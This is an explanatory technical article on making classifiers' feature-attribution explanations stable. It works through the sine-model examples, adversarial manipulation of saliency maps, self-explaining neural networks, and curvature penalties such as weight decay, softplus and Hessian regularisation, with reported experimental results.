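# Training models so that their explanations stay stable: smoothness penalties and the assumption of clean data

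## Why an explanation can change when the prediction does not

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "dog" or "cat", or a loan application to "repay" or "default". Many classifiers now come with a tool that explains each decision, nearly always by scoring how much each feature of the input counted. Researchers call this list of scores a feature attribution, and when the features are pixels they draw it as a heatmap, also known as a saliency map. The scores can change a great deal when the input changes too slightly for anyone to see and the decision stays the same. One remedy is to train the classifier with a smoothness penalty, a term that grows when explanations change quickly with the input, so that its explanations are steadier.

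### Two ways of scoring the features

A classifier is a function f with adjustable parameters θ. It takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training uses examples with known labels y and a loss L. The loss is a number that is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. The training algorithm adjusts θ step by step to lower the average loss, and θ stays fixed after training.

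The simplest feature attribution is the input gradient, ∇f(x), which gives the slope of the winning class's score with respect to each feature. If the slope is 3, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so it can miss a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to the feature, even though the feature is the only reason the output is 1.

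Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of information, such as an all-black image, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing one whose score is near zero. The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline. In the one-feature model, with a baseline of 0, the feature gets the full attribution of 1. Paths other than the straight line are also possible. Several proofs use sets of axioms to single out the straight line, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

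### Stability is not faithfulness

An explanation method has stability if similar inputs receive similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, turned this into a number. Write g(x) for the explanation of the prediction at x, and let z be a nearby input. The stability ratio is

‖g(x) − g(z)‖ / ‖x − z‖,

the size of the change in the explanation divided by the size of the change in the input. Its largest value over all z in a small region around x is the local Lipschitz constant. They estimated it by search, with a budget of 200 evaluations per point (40 for the slower methods), so their figures can miss the true worst case. In one of their examples a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308. The search produced a near-identical photograph with a probability of 0.7307 and a very different saliency map.

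Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note that no value of the ratio is right for every purpose, and they use it only to compare methods. Even comparisons require care, because multiplying a model's output by ten makes the ratio for its gradients ten times larger without changing how the features rank.

Stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations. The standard way to make predictions stable is *worst-case training*, which searches for the small input change that does the most harm, then lowers the loss on the changed input. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that this method often produces sparser heatmaps that are more stable under input noise. In the same experiments, however, explanations fluctuated while the class scores hardly changed.

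Faithfulness is a separate property, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. A method that returned the same heatmap for every photograph would have a stability ratio of zero but would explain nothing. A heatmap can also be very stable and still point to a misleading region, an objection that *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) raises against methods that only stabilize the heatmap. Claims that stability has improved explanations therefore need a separate measurement of faithfulness.

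### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model with two features,

f(x) = x₁ + 0.05 sin(40 x₂).

The first feature does nearly all the work. The second adds a ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.05 either way. The slope for x₁ is always 1, and the slope for x₂ is 2 cos(40 x₂). With x₁ held at 1:

| x₂ | Output | Slope for x₂ | Second derivative in x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | +2 | 0 |
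| 0.0393 | 1.050 | 0 | −80 |
| 0.0785 | 1.000 | −2 | 0 |

The output is the same to three decimals in the first and last rows, but the gradient explanation changes from "raising x₂ raises the score, twice as fast as x₁ does" to the exact opposite. The explanation moves by 4 and the input by 0.0785, so the stability ratio is about 51.

The second derivative is −80 sin(40 x₂). Its size never exceeds 80, so no pair of points can have a ratio above 80. The ratio of 51 is the average size of the second derivative between the two points. A shorter step around the middle row gives a ratio close to 80.

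In the middle row, a step of 0.01 in x₂ lowers the output by 0.004 and moves the slope from 0 to −0.78. For a small step δ in any smooth model, the output changes by about ∇f(x)·δ and the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A step at right angles to the gradient therefore barely changes the prediction, but it changes the explanation a lot if H is large in that direction. Input curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves, so it determines how fast a gradient explanation can change. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient is the same everywhere.

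Many image networks are not smooth in this sense. Their ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero, so the network's function consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. The gradient is constant within each piece but jumps at the kinks, so the stability ratio has no finite upper bound there.

Integrated gradients are much more stable on the sine model. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are x₁ and 0.05 sin(40 x₂), so the two end points of the table get nearly the same explanation, and the stability ratio never exceeds 2. This result depends on the two features contributing separately. In a deep network features interact, and the experiments that follow disturbed integrated gradients too.

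### Experiments on image networks

Two papers that appeared at conferences in 2019 made the problem widely known. One was *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which Ghorbani, Abid and Zou first circulated in 2017. They took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, that a pre-trained network classified correctly, and shifted pixels by at most 8 brightness levels while keeping the predicted label fixed. They then compared the explanations before and after the change for input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a reference input.

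Shifts in random directions left less than 30 per cent overlap, on average, among the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. That figure overstates the change, because a count of top pixels treats every small displacement as a loss. According to an appendix, random shifts altered local pockets of the heatmaps but did not substantially change their overall shape. Shifts chosen to disturb the explanation did change the shape. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the high scores to a cloud above the truck for all three methods, while the label remained "trailer truck". Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

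Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the number of input features. If a model computes a weighted sum w·x and then applies a nonlinear function, tiny shifts in every feature, each in the direction of its weight, add up. With 150,000 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, shifting each feature by 0.01 moves the sum by almost 4. This toy model does not yet explain their results, because the same shift also moves the prediction and multiplies every feature's score by the same factor, so the scores' relative sizes stay the same. In deeper networks, the directions that most change the explanation differ from those that most change the prediction, which they checked on 1,000 small images. Smaller images were also harder to attack, as the argument about the number of features implies.

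They also attributed the fragility to the network rather than the explanation method, a distinction that matters for any remedy. The gradient correctly describes the network at both the original photograph and the altered one, just as +2 and −2 are both correct slopes of the sine model.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went beyond disturbing explanations and chose what they would show. For each of six explanation methods, they altered 100 photographs so that each one's heatmap resembled that of a different photograph. In one example, a picture of a dog produced the heatmap of a cat picture. In another, the heatmap displayed a line of text stating that it had been manipulated. The predicted labels did not change, and the median change across the network's whole output was about 0.001. Results on three other networks were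 comparable.

Their account of the cause is geometric. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient can change direction sharply as the input moves along the surface, the surface must bend sharply. In the sine model, that surface is a wavy line. They call the large curvature "one important culprit", which allows for other causes.

The weakness appears to persist in more recent work. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that requires less than earlier ones did. It uses only a model's predictions and explanations, without access to its parameters, and alters each image once. The paper measures the total absolute change in the explanation as a percentage of the original explanation. At one setting that altered the image only faintly, the attack changed a DeepLIFT-based explanation of a vision transformer (a newer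 type of image network) by 72 per cent and the model's confidence by about one percentage point. Random noise changed the same explanation by 32 per cent.

On ResNet-18, an older and smaller network, the corresponding figures were 38 per cent for the attack and 35 per cent for noise, and when the attack changed fewer pixels, noise did slightly more damage. Pesce and colleagues' claim that their method clearly beats the noise baseline therefore holds for the transformer but hardly at all for ResNet-18 at these faint settings. The ResNet-18 result is more worrying for anyone who wants to use explanations, because ordinary noise can change them without an attacker.

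Explanations that are not built from gradients have the same problem. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a family of models that match images to text, whose heatmaps come from comparing patches of the image with a phrase. On ImageNet, the overlap between the top-scoring regions before and after the attack fell to about 0.5, where 1 means no change, while class probabilities moved by at most 0.004. The effect was much milder on a second dataset, Flickr30k, where the overlap stayed between 0.73 and 0.87.

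### Where a remedy can act

*Averaging explanations after training* does not change the model. The best-known version, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In the sine model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduces the swing in the slope for x₂ from ±2 to ±0.27 and the stability ratio from 51 to about 7. More noise gives more stability, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves an upper bound on the ratio that falls as the noise grows. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) replaces the plain average with an estimate of the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Averaging adds computing time to every explanation, typically 10 to 50 passes through the network for SmoothGrad. The averaged slope also describes the model's behaviour around the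 input rather than at the input itself.

*Changing the explanation method* takes less computation. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation on a copy of the network in which a smooth curve replaces the kink in each ReLU, which requires one forward pass and one backward pass. The prediction still comes from the original network, so the explanation describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction.

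Changing the model by training addresses the cause that Ghorbani and colleagues identified. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues distinguish this approach from their earlier smoothing because it makes the predicting network itself less curved, so its plain gradient is steadier without post-processing. In the sine model, this would mean cutting the ripple from 0.05 to 0.005, which would lower the largest second derivative from 80 to 8 and move the output by at most 0.045. Nothing of value would be lost if the ripple was noise, but if it was a real, minor pattern in the data, the model would now miss most of it.

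*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes an open debate over whether to patch the explanation methods or improve the models. The better remedy surely depends on the use. An engineer debugging a model wants the explanation to show small ripples in the model's output, because they are part of how the model actually behaves. A doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from the model wants to know which features it relies on consistently. For that purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation may need to be even more stable than the model.

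Penalties of this kind share one form, which Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, write for penalties on curvature. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over the training examples of [ L(f_θ(x), y) + λ Ω ].

L is the ordinary prediction loss, measured against labels assumed to be correct. Ω is the smoothness penalty, and the methods differ mainly in their choice of Ω. The penalty weight λ sets how much a unit of Ω counts relative to a unit of L, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

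We can calculate the trade-off between fit and smoothness for the sine model. Suppose the data contain the ripple of 0.05, x₂ is spread evenly over whole waves, L is the squared error and Ω is the squared second derivative in x₂. If training can change only the height a of the model's ripple, the result is a = 0.05 / (1 + 2,560,000 λ). A penalty weight λ of only 0.0000004 roughly halves the ripple, which lowers the largest stability ratio from 80 to about 40.

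## Self-explaining networks: keeping the coefficients steady

*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced one of the first smoothness penalties, along with a new kind of classifier. The self-explaining neural network (SENN) computes its explanation as part of making its prediction, so no separate tool has to reconstruct one afterwards.

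### A linear model whose coefficients vary

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are the same for every input, and they fully explain the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the multiplication and the sum but replaced the features and the fixed coefficients.

In place of the features they put concepts. An encoder h converts the input into a short list of numbers, h₁(x) to h_k(x), and each number is the degree to which one concept is present, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. In place of the fixed coefficients they put a second neural network, which computes new coefficients θ₁(x) to θ_k(x) for each input. (Here θ(x) stands for the outputs of a network, not for the trainable parameters θ in the general formula.) The score is

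f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x).

The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients. If "diagonal stroke" has a value of 0.8 and its coefficient for the digit 7 is 3, it adds 2.4 to the score for 7. Each class has its own coefficients, and those of the highest-scoring class explain the prediction. For tabular data, whose columns already have a meaning, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave out the encoder and set h(x) = x.

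The form alone does not explain the output, because different coefficients can produce the same value. For example, the sine model f(x) = x₁ + 0.05 sin(40 x₂) outputs 1.046 at the point (1, 0.5). The coefficients (1.046, 0) produce this output and suggest that x₂ has no effect, but (0, 2.091) also produce it and suggest that x₁ has none. At any input without zeros, we can construct such coefficients by dividing the output by either feature and setting the other coefficient to zero. The prediction loss is identical, so ordinary training does not favor coefficients that reflect the features' actual effects over arbitrary ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

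### How far the coefficients may move

Their constraint is that the coefficients may change only in proportion to the concepts. In its global form, there must be one number L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. They considered this too restrictive. Real data often lie on thin, irregular surfaces within the space of possible inputs, so a single bound may suit some regions badly, and their aim was only that neighbouring inputs should have similar coefficients. They therefore chose a local form. For every input x₀ there must be some distance δ and some number L such that the inequality holds between x₀ and all inputs closer than δ. Both δ and L may vary from place to place.

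The local form is weak because it sets no upper limit on L. When h(x) = x, any differentiable θ satisfies it, including the slopes of the sine model, with L = 80. In practice, the training penalty has to keep the coefficients steady.

The right-hand side also measures change in the concepts rather than in the input, so when a tiny change in the input shifts the concepts a lot, the coefficients may shift a lot too.

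### Deriving the penalty from the chain rule

Suppose first that the coefficients are fixed, and write z = h(x) for the concepts. The slope of f with respect to each concept is then simply that concept's coefficient. The chain rule connects these slopes to the input gradient:

∇f(x) = ∇_z f · J_h(x),

where J_h(x), the Jacobian, is the table of slopes of every concept with respect to every input feature.

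Now let the coefficients vary. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to go on behaving like the slope ∇_z f in the neighbourhood of x. Since that is hard to enforce directly, they put θ(x) in the place of ∇_z f in the chain rule and penalise the mismatch:

Ω = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖.

Standard software can compute every term, provided that both networks are differentiable.

The product rule shows what this quantity measures. A small step in the input changes the score in two ways, through the concepts and through the coefficients. The term θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x) covers the first, so the mismatch is whatever comes through the coefficients:

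Ω = ‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + h_k(x)∇θ_k(x)‖.

The penalty is zero when the coefficients are fixed, but not for the two arbitrary explanations of the sine model. At (1, 0.5) the true gradient is (1, 0.816), so the penalty is 0.82 for the coefficients (1.046, 0) and 1.62 for (0, 2.091). Training with the penalty therefore discourages both explanations.

The full loss has three parts:

L(f(x), y) + λ Ω + ξ L_h(x, x̂).

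The first term is the prediction loss, and λ is the penalty weight. The third term applies when the network learns its own concepts. A decoder reconstructs the input from the concepts as x̂, and L_h is large when the reconstruction is poor, so the concepts have to retain the relevant information. The researchers also encourage most concepts to be inactive for any one input, hoping that the concepts will overlap less. ξ sets the weight of this part. To show users what a learned concept means, they display the training examples that activate it most strongly.

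### A penalty of zero with unstable coefficients

The penalty is a proxy. It pushes θ(x) towards the local slope of the model, but it does not limit how fast that slope changes. A small variation on the sine model shows the gap:

f(x) = x₁ + 0.05 x₁ sin(40 x₂/x₁), for x₁ > 0.

With x₁ held at 1, this is the same function as before. Let h(x) = x and let the coefficients be the gradient, θ(x) = ∇f(x). For this function, θ₁x₁ and θ₂x₂ add up to f(x), so f has the form of a self-explaining model. The penalty is ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖, which is zero at every point.

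| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | +2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0785 | 1.000 | 1.16 | −2 | 0 |

The stability ratio between the two rows is about 51, as it was for the gradient of the original sine model. Both coefficients change quickly, but their changes cancel in the weighted sum that makes up Ω. The explanation is unstable even though it gives the true local slopes.

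This example depends on its coefficients being discontinuous at the origin, which also suggests why the penalty can work on real data. When h(x) = x and the penalty is zero everywhere, the coefficients cannot change along any straight line that starts at the origin. If they are also continuous at the origin, they must be the same everywhere, and the model is linear. Neural networks normally produce continuous coefficients, and researchers often rescale tabular data so that each column has a mean of zero, which places the origin in the middle of the data. Under those conditions, a large λ should push the whole model towards a linear one. Actual training applies the penalty only at the training examples and never drives it to zero, so neither the example nor a linear model describes a trained network exactly.

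*φ-Table* (2025), a paper on linear summaries of a whole model, proves a related result by constructing a case in which the summary fits the model perfectly but its coefficients are arbitrarily sensitive to small errors in the estimated correlations. Fit and coefficient stability therefore need separate checks for these summaries too.

### The experiments of 2018

Because the penalty does not bound the stability ratio, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured the ratio separately, again by searching for the worst neighbour of each test input. For SENN they divided the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts instead of the change in the input. They could follow gradients towards SENN's worst neighbour, but for most of the other methods they had to search by trial, as in their earlier comparison. This weaker search should have favoured those methods. They included LIME, which fits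 a small linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of present and absent features. For data with discrete values, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched only among the other records in the dataset.

SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods. The result is easiest to interpret on the tabular datasets, where h(x) = x and the denominator is the same for every method. With learned concepts, the ratio depends on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying every concept by ten and dividing every coefficient by ten makes the ratio a hundred times smaller without changing the predictions or the smoothness penalty.

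On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, test accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11 per cent at λ = 0 to 98.7 per cent at λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried. The other settings fell in between. However, nearly any reasonable network does well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, SENN reached 78.56 per cent, which they describe as on par for networks of that size.

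They also used COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants and the risk scores a company's algorithm gave them. They first removed records whose labels contradicted those of most identical records. SENN then classified 82.02 per cent correctly, against 78.54 per cent for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The penalty made the explanations more alike for one pair of records that differed only in whether the defendant was African American.

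The researchers varied the penalty strength λ on COMPAS and a breast cancer dataset and plotted accuracy against stability. Stronger penalties generally increased stability but lowered accuracy, though moderate ones often raised accuracy, which surprised the researchers. They attribute the gain to the penalty also keeping the network from fitting noise in the training data. That is plausible for small tables, but it gives no reason to expect a gain on large datasets, where such overfitting matters less.

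### The concepts can move instead

The most damaging criticism concerns the concepts, the half of the explanation that the penalty doesn't constrain. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST, then searched for small changes to an image that would give it the concept values of a different digit without changing the predicted label.

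In their main example, a 9 was altered so that its concept values were close to those of a 2, and it kept its label. Across the whole test set, the concept values of altered images were typically closer to those of some image of another digit than the values of unaltered images were to those of the nearest image of their own digit. The search could shift each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, as is usual for MNIST, a shift that large is visible, so the attack is cruder than the nearly invisible ones on ImageNet. A person would still recognise the altered image as a 9, though, while the explanation would describe something like a 2.

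Because the coefficients hardly moved, the numerator of the stability ratio stays small while the denominator grows, so a successful attack of this kind counts as excellent stability. Zheng and colleagues showed the extreme case with PrototypeDL, a network that compares an image with 15 learned prototypes and combines the distances with fixed coefficients, so its ratio is zero everywhere. They could still alter an image of a 2 so that the nearest prototype was a 0, again without changing the label.

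The example of the 9 also raises a doubt about faithfulness. A score depends only on concepts and coefficients. If the concepts resemble those of a 2 and the label is still 9, the coefficients must have determined the label, and they come from an ordinary neural network that nobody can interpret. A referee for NIPS (2018), which published the SENN paper, had made the more general objection that computing the coefficients with a neural network only moves the opacity elsewhere. The referee also complained that the stability condition makes the model interpretable only in a very small region around each input. That complaint seems less serious to me, since every explanation of a single prediction is local.

 

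Zheng and colleagues propose stabilising the concepts as well, either by worst-case training or by a second condition that limits how fast h may change with x. If the coefficients then change at most L₁ times as fast as the concepts, and the concepts at most L₂ times as fast as the input, the coefficients change at most L₁L₂ times as fast as the input.

Günther, Höhn and Schnuck tried this in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They first confirmed that small changes to an image could often make an ordinary SENN assign it the concepts of another class. Their own version trains on three images at a time, two from the same class and one from another. It pulls the concepts of the first two together and pushes those of the third away. It also penalizes how fast the concepts change with the input. Attacking the network with small image changes then rarely succeeded,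 and accuracy stayed similar. Because they introduced several modifications together, the contribution of the new penalty is unclear.

Later papers still disagree about whether concept-based models are robust. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent conflict to different definitions of robustness and different kinds of disturbance. SENN fits that account well, because its coefficients can be steady relative to its concepts even when those concepts are unsteady relative to the input.

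### Re-implementations and successors

Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues (2020), four students at the University of Amsterdam, rebuilt SENN from scratch in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, partly because the publicly available code appeared to contain a major bug. Their accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS were similar to those in the original paper, but accuracy fell significantly more as λ rose than that paper had reported. They also found that explanations that made sense were rare. They caution that many factors affect such experiments and do not call the original results invalid. Still, their findings weaken the claim that stabilizing explanations barely reduces accuracy, and suggest that the published examples of explanations were unusually good.

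Part of the difficulty is how SENN learns its concepts. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, Günther and his co-authors point out that SENN's autoencoder, a paired encoder and decoder, does not guarantee separate concepts and may retain information irrelevant to the prediction. The Amsterdam group replaced it with a variant designed to separate the concepts, but found that they still overlapped.

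Tabular data avoid the problem, because the features can serve as the concepts. *CoxSE* (Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues, 2024) applied the penalty to survival analysis, which estimates the risk of an event such as death over time. The standard Cox model gives each patient a risk score that is linear in the features. CoxSE lets the coefficients vary with the patient and penalises the distance between them and the input gradient. On records of 458,117 cancer patients, it ranked pairs of patients correctly 84.37 per cent of the time, compared with 84.35 per cent for DeepSurv, an unrestricted neural network, and 80.05 per cent for the linear Cox model. The final version appeared in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in January 2026.

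CoxSE's explanations were also more stable than SHAP's explanations of DeepSurv, but the comparison is uneven because CoxSE's explanations are slopes and SHAP's are contributions, which change with the input even when slopes do not. In the model f(x) = 3x, the slope is always 3, while the SHAP value is 3 times the difference between x and its average. The 2018 comparison between SENN and SHAP has the same problem. Alabdallah and colleagues attribute the improvement to the penalty but do not report CoxSE's stability without it.

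They selected the penalty weights by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out data. The selected weight was 0.5 on artificial data with a truly linear relationship and 0.00001 on the cancer data. This fits their remark that a very high weight turns the model into a linear one. A strong penalty doesn't reduce accuracy where the true relationship is linear, but elsewhere a weak one gives better accuracy. The near-perfect match with DeepSurv therefore shows that the architecture is accurate with a very light penalty, but not how accurate it would be with a heavy one.

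Other methods also let the coefficients vary with the input but control them differently. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) takes networks that generate a separate linear model for each input and adds a penalty for poor local fidelity. It reports better predictions and better explanations. *LiD-GLM* (2026) uses a hard limit instead of a penalty. The user chooses a Lipschitz constant, and the architecture keeps the model's departure from a generalised linear model within the corresponding bound.

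## Penalising the curvature of the network

Unlike SENN, most classifiers have no coefficients that a penalty could stabilise. If the explanation is the input gradient, training can make it more stable by reducing the network's curvature with respect to its input.

### How far a gradient can move

Take an input x and a nearby input x′, and move from one to the other in a straight line. Each small step δ changes the gradient by Hδ, as before, and adding up the steps gives the whole change:

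∇f(x′) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + t(x′ − x)) (x′ − x) dt

No step can contribute more than the norm of the Hessian times the length of the step. If H_max is the largest Hessian norm along the line, then

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ H_max ‖x′ − x‖.

The stability ratio of a gradient explanation between two inputs therefore never exceeds H_max. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a version of this bound for any curve between the two inputs in their paper on robust explanations (2020, final version 2022). For the sine model, the bound gives the same limit of 80 found earlier.

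The bound holds for both the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the size of the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it includes the curvature in every direction and is never smaller than the spectral norm. For a function of 3,072 features (the size of a CIFAR-10 image) with every eigenvalue equal to 1, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is about 55. Dombrowski and colleagues use the Frobenius norm, which gives a looser bound but is easy to estimate.

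The bound covers the plain gradient of one class's score. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input need an extra term, because their scores change with the input even where the gradient is constant. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* derives such a bound for integrated gradients in a one-layer model, and it includes the steepest slope as well as the curvature. The bound does not apply to LIME, SHAP or other methods that work from altered copies of the input. It limits the absolute size of the change, so even a small bound can allow a large relative change in an explanation whose scores are all tiny.

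### Two ways to lower the bound

For a network of one unit, f(x) = σ(w·x), where σ is the activation function, the same 2026 paper traces the curvature to its sources. The gradient is σ′(w·x) w. Between two inputs, σ′ can change by at most the largest value of |σ″| times the change in w·x, and that change is at most ‖w‖ ‖x′ − x‖. Multiplying by the length of w once more gives

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|σ″| ‖w‖² ‖x′ − x‖.

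Halving the weights cuts the limit to a quarter, and halving the activation's largest second derivative cuts it in half.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. With weight matrices W₁ to W_L, and an activation whose first and second derivatives never exceed s₁ and s₂ in size,

‖H‖ ≤ s₂ × the sum over m = 1, …, L of s₁^(L+m−2) (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_m‖)² ‖W_(m+1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖.

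Each term is the curvature that arises in one layer. The weights up to and including that layer appear twice as factors, because the second derivative applies the chain rule through them twice, and the later weights appear once. In a two-layer network, halving all the weights divides the first layer's term by 8 and the second layer's by 16.

This is a reason to use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Engineers already used it to reduce overfitting, but according to Dombrowski and colleagues, nobody had established its effect on explanations.

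The theorem indicates how to reduce the network's curvature, but not how large that curvature is. For six layers with a weight norm of 11 each and a second derivative of at most 2.5, the limit is more than eight trillion. One of the paper's trained networks, with six layers and an average weight norm of about 11, had an average Hessian norm of about 92. The comparison is rough because that network is convolutional, but the limit is still far too large to certify an explanation.

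### ReLU kinks and softplus

The theorem fails for ReLU units, because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink and no finite s₂ exists. Dombrowski and colleagues illustrate the jump with a network of two units:

g(x) = relu((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + relu((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

At (0, 0.01) only the first unit is active, and at (0, −0.01) only the second is. The output is 0.007 at both points, but the gradient is (0.71, 0.71) at the first and (0.71, −0.71) at the second. The stability ratio for this pair is about 71. For (0, 0.001) and (0, −0.001) it is about 707, and it keeps growing as the points approach each other.

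Softplus replaces the kink with a curve:

softplus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

The slope of softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−βz)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its second derivative is β times the slope times one minus the slope. This is largest where the slope is one half, where it equals β/4. Halving β halves this maximum, and as β grows the curve approaches ReLU. With β = 10, the slope rises from 0.12 at z = −0.2 to 0.88 at z = 0.2. In the two-unit network, whose weight vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, softplus keeps every stability ratio at or below 2.5 with β = 10 and 1.25 with β = 5.

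Training could in principle undo the smoothing, because doubling the first layer's weights and the hidden layers' biases, and halving the last layer's weights, exactly compensates for halving β. This did not happen in the networks that Dombrowski and colleagues trained, whose weight norms stayed about the same whatever the value of β. Softplus may be less useful in newer architectures. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out that vision transformers already use a smooth activation, so the benefit of smoothing it further is unclear.

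Weight decay also helps a network that keeps its ReLU units, though in a weaker sense. Dombrowski and colleagues show that each kink between x and x′ can change the gradient by no more than the product of the layers' weight norms, so smaller weights lower the limit on each change. But this limit doesn't shrink as the two inputs approach each other, so the stability ratio still has no upper bound.

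### Penalising a matrix without computing it

Weight decay and softplus act on the curvature indirectly. The direct method adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian to the training loss as the penalty Ω. For a CIFAR-10 image, the Hessian has more than nine million entries, and computing it takes one backward pass per feature, for every image at every training step.

Random vectors avoid this. Let v be a vector whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of Hv is a weighted sum of the entries of v. Squaring that sum gives products of different entries of v, which average to zero, and squares of single entries, which average to one. The expected value of ‖Hv‖² is therefore the sum of the squared entries of H, which is its squared Frobenius norm, and averaging ‖Hv‖² over many draws approximates it.

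Automatic differentiation produces Hv without ever forming H:

1. A forward pass computes the class score and a backward pass computes its gradient ∇f(x).
2. The program multiplies the gradient by v, which gives a single number, v·∇f(x).
3. A second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to x. Since v is constant, the result is Hv.
4. The program adds the squared length of Hv, times the penalty weight, to the loss. The usual parameter update then has to differentiate through all the steps above.

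One random vector per image was enough in practice. Dombrowski and colleagues measured a relative error of about 6 per cent with a single draw, and averaging over a batch reduces it further. A single draw works less well if the function curves in only one direction. At the crest of the sine model's ripple, the true value is 6,400, but a draw with v₂ = 0.5 gives an estimate of 1,600. The extra passes slow training, by a factor of about four in Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments with explicit curvature penalties.

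The penalty requires a smooth activation. In a ReLU network the second derivative of the score is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it is undefined, so the computed penalty would be zero no matter how sharply the gradient jumps.

### What the three measures achieved

Dombrowski and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in well over a hundred configurations. They added random noise to the test images and calculated the correlation between the gradient explanations for the original and noisy images, where 1 means an identical pattern. The table shows selected results for their strongest noise, which had a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range.

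| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty weight | Accuracy (%) | Correlation | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ReLU | 0 | 85.75 | 0.32 | – |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | 0 | 88.63 | 0.45 | – |
| 0.005 | ReLU | 0 | 86.10 | 0.62 | – |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 88.84 | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | 86.80 | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.000001 | 88.24 | 0.73 | 17.7 |
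| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0001 | 86.54 | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, β = 10 | 0.01 | 82.72 | 0.90 | 0.4 |

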